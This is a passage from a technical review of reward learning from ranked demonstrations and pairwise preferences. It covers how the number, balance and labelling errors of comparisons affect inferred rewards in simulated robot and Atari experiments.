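In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as good an estimate as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone, respectively. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. On a robot-arm task where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the extra ones concentrated the prior in the wrong place and slowed learning, though three were still better than none. Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm. Most preferred the robot trained with one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one trained with five demonstrations. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

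The formula for the prior depends only on what a demonstration contains, not on what else the person could have done, so it can favour the wrong candidate. If the delivery robot's owner demonstrates run B, with three deliveries and one puddle, the formula treats the puddle as evidence that the owner likes puddles. At β_D = 1, it makes the candidate that rewards puddles (W3) four times as probable as the true one (W1). Here one correct label, A ≻ C, is enough to make W1 more probable than W3, but a stronger prior would take more labels to overcome.

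Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) develop DemPref further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* and argue that the learner should get demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but having it early lets the learner choose better questions.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) turns demonstrations into orderings instead. Its method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner has done so far and failed demonstrations below it. It then adds any ranking among the demonstrations and any preferences between pieces of the learner's behaviour. The likelihood extends Plackett–Luce to orderings that leave some pairs unranked. LEOPARD therefore adds no information about the size of gaps, only comparisons that the person never had to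 make. Some of these comparisons can be wrong. In a cliff-walking task, the learner's own attempts could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins dropped the assumption that the attempts were better.

They also explain why a simpler likelihood fails. One could take the probability of picking any of the good demonstrations from a pool that also contains the learner's attempts:

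Σ_demonstrations exp(R) / [Σ_demonstrations exp(R) + Σ_attempts exp(R)],

where R is the predicted return. A single high-scoring demonstration is enough to make this probability high. Training also raises each demonstration's return in proportion to its share of the top sum. Suppose a randomly initialised network happens to give two demonstrations returns of 1 and 0. The first receives 73% of the upward push and the second 27%. Once the difference has grown to 3, the split is 95% to 5%. The network locks in its initial ranking of the demonstrations, although that ranking was an accident. LEOPARD avoids this because every good demonstration has to beat the learner's attempts separately.

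In four simulated tasks, LEOPARD scored well above two other ways of combining preferences with good demonstrations. On one running task it scored 5,650, while the best alternative scored 1,540. The best mix of feedback depended on the task. Good demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, adding preferences helped on a third, and good plus failed demonstrations worked best on cliff-walking. Programs generated all the feedback, and the rankings of demonstrations contained no errors.

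### The case for plain orderings

Those who keep to plain orderings can reply that extra information is only useful if people supply it reliably. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to online workers, 100 for each task. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the higher number. Shah and colleagues converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors. Five tasks had known answers:

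| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| People's ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than scoring them every time. A correct score still carries more information than a correct comparison, and according to Shah and colleagues' theory, comparisons are better only if their error is low enough. The researchers recommend measuring the error of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

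Later studies mostly agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. They used the five-point scale very differently, with the share of extreme scores ranging from 10% to 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that comparisons were faster and more consistent, but it had only eight participants. The evidence from translation is mixed. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people were more consistent with themselves when they compared translations than when they scored them (0.51 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect). Agreement between people was about the same for comparisons (0.24) and scores (0.23), but adjusting for how each person used the scale raised agreement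 on scores to 0.28.

Researchers can also get more information from orderings without asking people for numbers. Palan and colleagues found in simulation that ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated people gave fewer wrong answers when they could answer "about equal" instead of guessing on close pairs.

These results are stronger evidence against scoring items one at a time than against sliders or stated payments, which show the person two options side by side. If the size of a slider answer seems unreliable, a learner could use only its direction. But that direction may be less reliable than a plain choice, since workers in Shah and colleagues' study produced worse orderings when they had to think in numbers.

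## How the number and balance of demonstrations change the inferred reward

A person who gives only orderings can still teach the learner more by ranking more demonstrations or more varied ones. Studies that add demonstrations usually add variety too, so it is hard to tell which change improves the inferred reward.

More labels don't always help. In the delivery robot example, suppose the owner compares ten pairs of runs and labels them all correctly. In each pair, the better run makes two more deliveries and enters one more puddle, as with B and A. With β = 2, the probability of the true candidate, W1, falls from 33% to 6%, because the two candidates that don't penalise puddles assign these labels a higher probability. The three labels on A, B and C raised the probability of W1 to 85%.

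*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of comparisons as a problem of experimental design. Some of the methods it covers select comparisons using an information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. For the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, this matrix is

Σ β² p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labels, ΔΦ is a pair's difference vector and p is the probability that the person orders the pair correctly. More labels make the matrix larger, but each one adds information only along its own difference vector. Ten labels with the difference vector (2, 1) therefore add nothing in the direction at right angles to it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when two runs have equal returns and about 0.01 when the person would order them correctly 99% of the time. The most useful pairs therefore have similar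 returns but very different features. With a neural-network reward the matrix is only a local approximation, and the review notes that researchers have not fully studied how good it is.

### Ranking random runs in small grid worlds

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on 100 random 6×6 grid worlds with four yes/no features spread across the squares. The demonstrations were random walks of up to 20 steps, which a program ranked by true return without errors. They then found the best policy for the posterior mean reward and measured its loss, meaning how far its true return fell short of the optimum. They also tested Bayesian IRL, which assumes that demonstrations are close to optimal.

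| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, ranked random runs | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal runs preferred to random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL, optimal runs | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

Two ranked runs give a single label, which is very little information about four weights. Ten runs give 45 labels, of which at most nine are separate constraints, and the loss falls by a factor of nearly 100. Going from 20 to 30 runs more than doubles the number of labels, from 190 to 435, but the loss stays at 0.006. Ten ranked random walks were about as useful as ten optimal demonstrations. (The tiny difference between 0.019 and 0.020 means nothing, since a second test of Bayesian REX gave 0.026.)

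More data did not help Bayesian IRL when the demonstrations were random. The method models random behaviour as a deliberate attempt to earn reward, so the inferred reward is about as inaccurate with 30 demonstrations as with two.

Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that learns from good and bad examples. They took 20 ranked random runs and labelled the best few good and the worst few bad. The loss fell from 1.120 with one run on each side to 0.843 with two, then rose to 1.124 with five and 2.111 with ten, probably because the tenth-best of 20 random runs isn't good behaviour. Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 with the full ranking of 20 runs. The two methods also interpret a label differently, so the difference in loss may not come only from using groups instead of a ranking.

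The second row of the table is the best evidence that the mix matters. When Bayesian REX learned only that optimal runs were better than random ones, two demonstrations were enough to bring the loss down to 0.051. But the loss then stalled at 0.034, nearly six times the loss from the same number of ranked random runs. Many different reward functions fit the labels in this test, because each label compares excellent behaviour with something much worse and none compares two mediocre runs. The remaining loss is still small in practical terms, given that Bayesian IRL had losses of around 3 when it misinterpreted random behaviour.

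The results for ranked random runs don't separate the effect of having more runs from the effect of having more varied ones. Each new random walk crosses a different mix of squares, so it adds variety as well as labels.

### Occasional failures with few demonstrations

Averages can also hide the effect of adding demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Brown repeated their search for the position of a penalty with different numbers of demonstrations in two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, where the true positions were 8 and 10. They set all margins to zero and recorded the squared error over five training runs. The demonstration counts appear to be per group, since the result for 100 matches their main test, which used 100 good and 100 bad runs.

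| Demonstrations per group | Cross-group labels | HalfCheetah error (± spread) | Ant error (± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 50.68 ± 98.68 | 0.78 ± 0.54 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.41 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.073 ± 0.12 | 0.20 ± 0.29 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 0.017 ± 0.017 | 0.011 ± 0.009 |

A single failed training run may explain most of the 390-fold drop in HalfCheetah error between 20 and 50 demonstrations. At 20 demonstrations, the standard deviation is 98.68, or 1.95 times the mean, which suggests that one run failed completely. For five errors that can't be negative, that ratio is at most about 2, and it approaches that limit only if one error is far larger than the rest. One run that missed by about 16 units and four that missed by little more than one would produce this mean and standard deviation. If that is what happened, the typical squared error fell by a factor of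 about ten.

Five runs are too few to estimate how often such disasters happen, which someone relying on the learned constraint would want to know. Even five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

Finding a boundary depends mainly on runs that end near it. A good run that stops at 7.9 and a bad run that reaches 8.1 locate the HalfCheetah boundary better than hundreds of runs that stay far from it. Collecting more runs makes such close pairs more likely, but a person could also supply them deliberately. Papadimitriou and Brown always used groups of equal size, so their results don't show whether unequal groups would have done worse.

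### Why pair counts are misleading

A set of g good and b bad demonstrations produces g × b labels, one for each pair of a good and a bad demonstration. The table shows this number for different splits of 20 demonstrations, along with the number of ways a person could sort the demonstrations into the two groups if the group sizes are fixed in advance.

| Ordering of 20 demonstrations | Labels | Possible answers | Most information it can carry |
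|---|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 2 bad | 36 | 190 | 7.6 bits |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 100 | 184,756 | 17.5 bits |
| Full ranking | 190 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 bits |

The last column is an upper limit, because with only a few features most of these answers are geometrically impossible. It is still a better guide than the number of labels, since 100 labels can contain less information than 19, even when none of the 100 is redundant. In a full ranking of 20 runs, the 19 labels between neighbours imply all 100 labels from a split into the top ten and the bottom ten. The labels from the split never form a chain, because no run is both better than one run and worse than another, so with enough features none of the 100 follows from the others.

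A lopsided split also makes the result depend heavily on a few runs. With 18 good runs and two bad ones, each bad run appears in half of the 36 labels. Suppose the delivery robot passed a red door during one of the bad runs. The learner would then have 18 labels that seem to count against red doors, all from one coincidence. Another good run adds two more labels, but these only compare it with the same two bad runs. With ten runs in each group, any one run appears in only a tenth of the labels.

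A balanced set of demonstrations can still lack variety. Two bad runs that fail in different ways may be more useful than ten that make nearly the same mistake.

### Two extra trajectories in Breakout

Brown and colleagues showed how much a couple of unusual trajectories can change a posterior. They used Bayesian REX on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Bayesian REX first learned from 12 ranked demonstrations, the best of which scored 32. They then evaluated several policies under the posterior, including one that never releases the ball and so never scores.

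They added one trajectory from this idle policy, ranked below all 12 demonstrations, and one from a policy trained on the most probable reward, ranked above them all. This raised the number of labels from 66 to 91.

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean, before → after | 5th percentile, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-trained version | 1.9 | 1.5 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.3 |
| Most-trained version | 41.2 | 13.9 → 26.3 | 6.2 → 17.1 |
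| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 → 606.8 | −370.2 → 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 → −5.0 | 1.0 → −13.5 |

Before the change, the idle policy had a higher predicted mean than any version trained on the true score. Its 5th percentile was also above that of the least-trained version, so the pessimistic measure didn't single it out. The best policy had by far the worst 5th percentile. Brown and colleagues suggest this was because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the posterior still allowed rewards that favour hitting only the lower ones.

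With the two extra trajectories, both measures ranked all these policies correctly. Many more labels on short snippets from the original demonstrations would not have corrected either error, because none of those demonstrations showed a player holding the ball or clearing the upper rows.

This test was easy, however, because the new trajectories came from the same two policies whose predictions had been wrong, and Brown and colleagues already knew which policy was good. They did not have to find out which behaviour was missing from the data, which is harder than correcting a known problem.

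### When the data contains mostly good behaviour

Many systems collect comparisons while a robot is learning, so the mix of behaviour in the dataset changes as the robot improves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this effect in HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the robot trained between rounds of data collection, for a total of up to eight million steps. Longer training filled the dataset with high-reward behaviour, while shorter training left a more even spread.

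McKinney and colleagues then froze each learned reward and used it to train new robots from scratch. Longer training improved the original robot but made the new ones worse. They suspect the reward model had overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to an untrained robot, which mostly behaves badly. The problem didn't show up in the original robot, because it had learned alongside the reward.

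This is the clearest evidence that the mix matters when the number of labels stays the same, but the explanation is still a hypothesis. McKinney and colleagues found no significant increase in failures in small worlds where the reward model learned a value for each state.

Poor coverage did cause problems in one of those small worlds. That world had two rooms, and the robot earned reward for staying in the inner one, so the data contained little from the outer room. A single neural network sometimes assigned a high reward there by accident, and some new robots pursued it. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, without adding any labels, the accidental rewards shrank and every new robot did at least as well as the original.

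Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, came close to separating the effect of the number of labels from that of the number of trajectories. In three simulated flying tasks, they varied the number of labels with 200 trajectories, then the number of trajectories with 1,000 labels. Cutting either number to a quarter of its usual amount did not reduce performance much. With 50 trajectories, the 1,000 labels covered 82% of all possible pairs, compared with 5% with 200 trajectories, so this much redundancy among the labels did little harm.

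In Bewley and colleagues' experiments, each trajectory came from one episode of the aircraft's own training, so fewer trajectories also meant less practice. They did not vary the balance of good and bad flights. In one task, the aircraft was supposed to stay 20 units from another plane, but the learned reward had no rule for distances below 43.3. They suggest that the labels may have contained too few comparisons to reveal the ideal distance.

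### Choosing which pairs to compare

A learner can seek out variety by choosing its own questions. The usual method is to pick the pair with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − average of H(answer | w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the posterior. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will reply. The average is how much of that uncertainty would remain if the learner knew the weights, because people are inconsistent on close pairs. The difference is large when the plausible rewards all predict a confident answer but disagree about which one.

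If the delivery robot's three candidates are equally likely and β = 2, comparing A with C has an expected gain of 0.45 bits. Comparing B with C has an expected gain of 0.16 bits, and comparing B with A only 0.07. The owner would need several comparisons like B with A to get as much information as one comparison of A with C.

Volume removal, an older criterion, chooses the question whose answer will remove the most from the posterior before rescaling. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) notes that it does poorly when trajectories are similar. If two trajectories are identical, for example, every reward gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the total. No question can guarantee a larger reduction, yet the learner gains no information from this one. Information gain correctly gives it a value of zero. In tests by Bıyık and colleagues, information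 gain needed fewer questions than volume removal, and participants in two tasks significantly preferred the behaviour it led to.

The advantage over random questions is less consistent. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) reports that chosen questions improved predictions faster than random ones in a simulated driving task. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of approximating the posterior over a neural-network reward, using 60 labels on each of 12 control tasks. Information gain was the only criterion for choosing questions that matched or beat random choice with all five. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer did worse than random choice with at least one, perhaps because it can favour pairs whose two options are almost equally good.

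Predicting labels better did not necessarily produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from the five methods, all the policies performed similarly, either matching policies trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse. A program generated the labels in these tests. In a separate test with labels from many people, none of the methods predicted the labels well.

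*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection for language models, with equal numbers of labels. It casts doubt on the benefits of active selection and notes that a strong model may already produce a rich set of candidate replies, which leaves less for active selection to add.

The available trajectories also limit what active selection can do. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches for informative pairs within a fixed set of recordings, which avoids running the robot again. But no search of the 12 Breakout demonstrations could have found a player who never releases the ball. Shi and Knox avoid this limit by constructing hypothetical outcomes, though the person must then compare outcomes they have never seen. They suggest rounding the numbers to make them easier to judge.

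People may also overlook the feature that a question is meant to test. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature on each question. The robot directs the person's attention to certain features and assumes that those features influence the answer more.

### An experiment to separate number from balance

Existing experiments come close to the right design. When Brown, Ek and Mullins combined several kinds of feedback, they used less of each, for example half the usual number of preferences with half the usual number of good demonstrations. Their results were noisy even with 16 training runs per setting, and they recommend studying the proportions more closely. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations and the variety of tasks separately. Increasing either helped until the gains levelled off, but the demonstrations were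 unranked.

The grid worlds would suit a cleaner test, since the true reward is known and each trial takes little compute. To test balance, an experimenter could take 20 runs and compare three sets of 36 labels: all the pairs from an 18/2 split, a random 36 of the 100 pairs from a 10/10 split, and a random 36 of the 190 pairs from a full ranking. To test number, they could spread 36 labels over 10, 20 or 30 runs with the same range of returns. A third test could keep the runs and the number of labels fixed, and vary whether the difference vectors of the chosen pairs point in similar or different directions.

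All the labels should be correct, so that labelling errors don't affect the result. The experimenter should measure both the policy's loss and how close the posterior is to the true weights, and repeat each condition hundreds of times to estimate how often learning fails completely. If only the number of labels matters, the three sets of 36 should do equally well. If variety matters more, accuracy should depend on the information matrix's weakest direction, even when the number of labels and the split stay the same.

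## How much random labelling errors change the inferred reward

Early experiments suggested that learning from a ranking still works with a fair number of labelling mistakes, but several later ones found serious harm at lower error rates. The findings conflict partly because the experimenters introduced different kinds of mistakes. Most experimenters also judged the inferred reward by how well a policy trained on it performed, and a policy can perform well even when the reward is poor.

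Wrong labels can move the posterior, so that the learner favours the wrong weights or is too sure of them. They can also change how the learned reward orders unranked trajectories and how a policy trained on that reward behaves. These effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose mistakes lead the delivery robot to treat a puddle as 1.2 times as bad as a delivery is good, when the true ratio is 1. The posterior has clearly moved, and two runs with nearly equal returns may swap ranks, but the robot may still drive the same route.

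### Swapping neighbours in a ranking

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. They put nine poor demonstrations in the correct order, then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list. They measured the noise level as the share of the 36 pairs that ended up in the wrong order, and repeated the experiment nine times at each level. Performance fell gradually as the noise increased, and T-REX still worked fairly well with up to about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five of the 36, in the wrong order.

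The task left plenty of room for labelling errors. The best of the nine demonstrations travelled 3.7 units, a policy trained with T-REX on the correct ranking travelled 15.1, and a policy trained on the true reward travelled 15.9. For the policy to do well, the learned reward mainly has to favour moving forward, and the 31 correct labels are probably still enough for it to learn that. The robot also received a penalty for using too much force, but this penalty was fixed, so wrong labels could not change it.

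Brown and colleagues also tried a more natural source of mistakes. The demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of its training, and they ranked later demonstrations as better. Programs improve unevenly, so this order contains some errors. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in seven of eight sets of demonstrations across three simulated robots, the same seven as with the correct rankings. Compared with the correct rankings, ranking by age reduced the distance travelled from 15.1 to 10.7 with the nine Hopper demonstrations, but increased it from 46.9 to 51.4 in one HalfCheetah test.

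### Why the number of wrong labels is misleading

Swapping two neighbouring runs is about the mildest mistake a person can make in a ranking. It reverses only one label, usually between runs of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reversed label lowers the log-likelihood of the true weights in proportion to the difference in return between the two runs, so swapping neighbours usually lowers it only slightly.

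Misplacing a single demonstration can do much more damage, because moving it k places reverses k labels. If someone ranks the worst of 12 demonstrations first, 11 of the 66 labels are wrong. That is 17%, only slightly more than the error rate T-REX tolerated on Hopper, but all 11 wrong labels favour the same demonstration and therefore whatever features it has.

The table compares three ways of getting 11 labels wrong, assuming each demonstration's return is one unit higher than the next one's. The differences in return across all 66 pairs add up to 286 units.

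| How the 11 wrong labels arise | Total difference in return that they reverse |
|---|---|
| Shuffling runs within groups of three neighbours | 15 |
| Flipping 11 random labels independently | 48 on average |
| Ranking the worst demonstration first | 66 |

The misplaced demonstration therefore counts against the true weights more than four times as heavily as the small shuffles do.

A misplaced demonstration can also be harder to detect than a single reversed label, because it still leaves a coherent ranking. Reversing only the label between the best and worst runs, for example, would contradict the other labels.

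One mistake can also produce several wrong labels when a person sorts demonstrations into groups. Suppose they sort 20 demonstrations into ten good and ten bad, but swap one good run with one bad run. Of the 100 resulting pairwise labels, 81 correctly rank a good run above a bad one, and one wrongly ranks the misplaced bad run above the misplaced good one. The other 18 compare two good runs or two bad runs. These are all right if the person confused the two runs closest to the dividing line, and all wrong if they confused the best run with the worst. On average, a random swap produces ten wrong labels.

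The same kind of swap does more damage when the split is uneven. With 18 good runs and two bad ones, it leaves only 17 of the 36 labels ranking a truly good run above a truly bad one.

### Crowd workers and majority votes

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with labelling mistakes made by people. They showed online workers pairs of videos from the 12 demonstrations for each Atari game and asked which player did better. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one as the label. They left out pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which removed between 7 and 12 of the 66 pairs per game.

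| Game | Wrong labels after voting | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 20 of 54 (37%) | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 7 of 59 (12%) | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 24 of 58 (41%) | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13 of 58 (22%) | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 11 of 54 (20%) | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 14 of 58 (24%) | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
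| Seaquest | 11 of 56 (20%) | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 9 of 59 (15%) | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed to do so in Enduro, Pong and Hero, but it had also failed in Hero with a correct ranking. Brown and colleagues report that the labels were 63% to 88% accurate, but their detailed results give 58.6% for Enduro.

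The share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the final score. The Beam Rider score was slightly higher with 37% of the labels wrong than with none, while the Pong agent failed with 20% wrong. Q*bert's score doubled, but the wrong labels are very unlikely to have caused the improvement. Each score is the best of three training runs, so luck probably explains many of the differences. Enduro shows the clearest harm, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the labels.

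Voting should have removed far more of the errors. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. With six votes and ties left unlabelled, the figure is about 2%. After voting, the labels were still wrong between 12% and 41% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce those error rates only if each worker were wrong between 33% and 47% of the time, which is close to guessing.

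Brown and colleagues suspected that some workers chose at random, but random answers also produce many ties. If every worker on Beam Rider had picked a side and been wrong 45% of the time, about 30% of the pairs would have tied, but only 18% dropped out. This suggests that some pairs misled most of the people who saw them, and voting can't correct shared errors. The evidence is weak, though, because a "Not Sure" answer can prevent a tie by leaving an odd number of votes.

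### Labels flipped at random

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of the comparisons. The researchers repeated the training with labels from a program that knew the true reward and deliberately gave wrong answers at varying rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect on the final score in most games, but significantly lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge.

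In Montezuma's Revenge, the player rarely scores. Many pairs of short clips contain no points, so the labeller marks them as equal. The learner then depends on a small number of informative labels, which probably explains why mistakes are so harmful there. The effect of a wrong label depends on how many correct labels on similar pairs there are to outweigh it, and a set of 6,800 labels can include very few of these.

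*B-Pref* found more widespread harm at a similar error rate. It compares two methods of learning from preferences on four simulated tasks. Two involve walking, with a two-legged and a four-legged robot, and two use a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into place. One simulated teacher, Mistake, reverses the correct label 10% of the time. Another, Stoc, makes errors according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Over ten training runs per setting, both methods often performed poorly with either teacher, although they did fairly well with correct labels. Letting a teacher skip poor pairs or declare a tie did little harm, and on the four-legged robot it gave better results than always forcing a choice.

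Several differences could explain why a 10% error rate was harmful in B-Pref when T-REX tolerated 15% on Hopper. B-Pref's Mistake teacher is as likely to reverse an obvious pair as a close one, whereas the T-REX test swapped neighbours in the ranking, which mainly affects close pairs. Ibarz and colleagues, who found little harm in most games, allowed for a small rate of random answers in their likelihood, equivalent to ε = 0.05, but the methods in B-Pref did not. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

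The timing of labels matters too. In B-Pref, the simulated teacher keeps labelling while the robot learns, so an early mistake can worsen the behaviour used in later comparisons. Cheng and colleagues saw the start of this problem in two walking tasks with 30% of the labels flipped. The robots first explored without labels, then switched to a reward learned from the noisy ones. Their performance dropped sharply at the switch because a poor reward leads to wrong estimates of which actions are valuable, and these can undo what the robot learned while exploring. Training the reward model before the switch made the drop smaller and the recovery faster.

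Continued labelling can also correct errors in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw a player's score fall temporarily while its predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, because the player had found behaviour that the learned reward overvalued. Once that behaviour became common, it appeared in new comparisons, and the labeller could mark it down. When they trained new players on a finished reward model without further labels, the players did much worse in three of the nine games. A fixed set of ranked demonstrations has the same disadvantage, since there are no later labels to correct errors in the first ones.

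### When a good policy hides a damaged reward

Rajaram and colleagues measured the learned reward as well as the policy. They took existing sets of 100 to 500 comparisons, mostly labelled by people, and flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that were not ties. They learned a reward from each set and used it to train policies on a fixed collection of recordings, with eight training runs per setting. The table gives averages over six collections, four from simulated walking or hopping robots and two from a simulated kitchen. Preference Transformer is a neural-network reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. SARA, Rajaram and colleagues' own method, compares sets of trajectories instead of pairs.

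| | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer, policy score | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer, correlation with true reward | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| SARA, policy score | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| SARA, correlation with true reward | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Flipping 10% of the labels halved the correlation between Preference Transformer's inferred reward and the true reward, but the policies trained on the inferred reward scored the same. At 20%, the correlation almost disappeared, yet the policies kept most of their score. The contrast was even greater in one walking dataset that includes expert behaviour, where flipping 20% of the labels cut the correlation from 0.50 to 0.11 but lowered the score only from 109.7 to 109.4.

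Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76, about the same as those trained on either method's rewards from unflipped labels. A high score in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right, probably because the training method keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. If much of that behaviour is good, the policy will be good with almost any reward. A robot free to explore would have more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

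The correlations are an imperfect measure because they compare rewards at individual steps, and a reward can be wrong about many steps but still rank whole trajectories correctly. The true reward in these tasks also only approximates what the labellers were asked to judge. The original labels probably contained some mistakes too. If 10% were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all the labels would raise the error rate to 26%.

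Chance also has a large effect on the scores. On one Hopper dataset, Preference Transformer's score rose from 74 to 86 when 10% of the labels were flipped, then fell to 50 at 20%. On another dataset, the score of a third method, which trains a policy without learning a separate reward, fell from 108 to 29 at 20%, then rose to 55 at 40%. Eight training runs are too few to read much into any one of these numbers.

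Labelling errors can also seem harmless when something else is limiting performance. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) simulated 12 users who wanted a robot to move at different speeds, heights or levels of energy use, and learned a separate reward for each user. With ordinary policy training, average satisfaction over four tasks was 0.245 with correct labels and 0.251 with B-Pref's kind of noise. The paper's own training procedure raised satisfaction to 0.38 with correct labels, so ordinary training had been limiting performance. On one task, noise lowered satisfaction from 0.51 to 0.39 with the better procedure, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 with the ordinary one. Label quality may therefore matter more as training improves.

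For language models, Rajaram and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2025), in which Bradley–Terry reward models did worse than a simpler classifier once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier predicts whether people would prefer a given reply, without modelling the comparison between two replies. Rajaram and colleagues put realistic error rates between 5% and 38%, and note that labellers disagree about 25% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and people err independently, 25% disagreement means each person is wrong about 15% of the time. If people want different things, some of the disagreement isn't error.

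### What random errors do to the posterior

These experiments all trained policies, and none measured a posterior. Rajaram and colleagues came closest to testing how a noisy reward ranks new trajectories. Brown and colleagues computed full posteriors with Bayesian REX, but they used correct rankings for their Atari results and list accurate preferences among the assumptions behind the method's performance bounds.

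Under this likelihood, flipping one label shifts the centre of a roughly bell-shaped posterior but leaves its width the same. Suppose a single reward weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, β is 1, and the two runs in a pair differ by 20 in the corresponding feature total. Flipping that pair's label moves the centre by 0.1² × 20 = 0.2, or two standard deviations. Because the posterior moves without widening, its 5th percentile may well be on the wrong side of the true value.

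Random errors can cancel out. In the delivery example, flipping B ≻ A makes the owner seem to dislike puddles more, flipping A ≻ C makes the owner seem to dislike them less, and the two effects are equally strong at the true weights. Flipping B ≻ C doesn't favour either direction. If the owner compares these three pairs many times and 10% of the answers to each are flipped, the learner still finds the right ratio between the puddle and delivery weights.

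Labelling errors no longer cancel when run D is included. Suppose the owner compares all six pairs equally often, makes the errors that the Bradley–Terry model predicts at β = 2, and then records 10% of the answers backwards. If the learner assumes β = 2 and no recording errors, its best-fitting direction moves from −45° to about −50°, which makes a puddle 1.2 times as bad as a delivery is good. With 20% recorded backwards, the direction moves to about −55° and the ratio rises to 1.4.

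Most of this bias comes from comparing B and D. Both runs enter one puddle, and the only difference is that B makes three more deliveries. Under the model, the owner should get this pair wrong about once in 70 comparisons, but with 10% of the answers flipped it happens about once in nine. The model does not allow for careless answers, so the learner underestimates how much deliveries matter. More comparisons would only concentrate the posterior more tightly around the wrong ratio. Including the correct mistake rate in the likelihood would remove the bias.

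Whether the robot's behaviour changes depends on the choices it faces. Suppose it can make four extra deliveries by entering three extra puddles, and the owner would want it to. With a ratio of 1.2, the puddles cancel out the reward from 3.6 deliveries, so the robot still enters them. With a ratio of 1.4, they cancel out slightly more than four, so it avoids them. An experimenter who looked only at the route would see no effect from 10% errors and a sudden change somewhere before 20%, even though the inferred reward gets worse throughout as the error rate rises.

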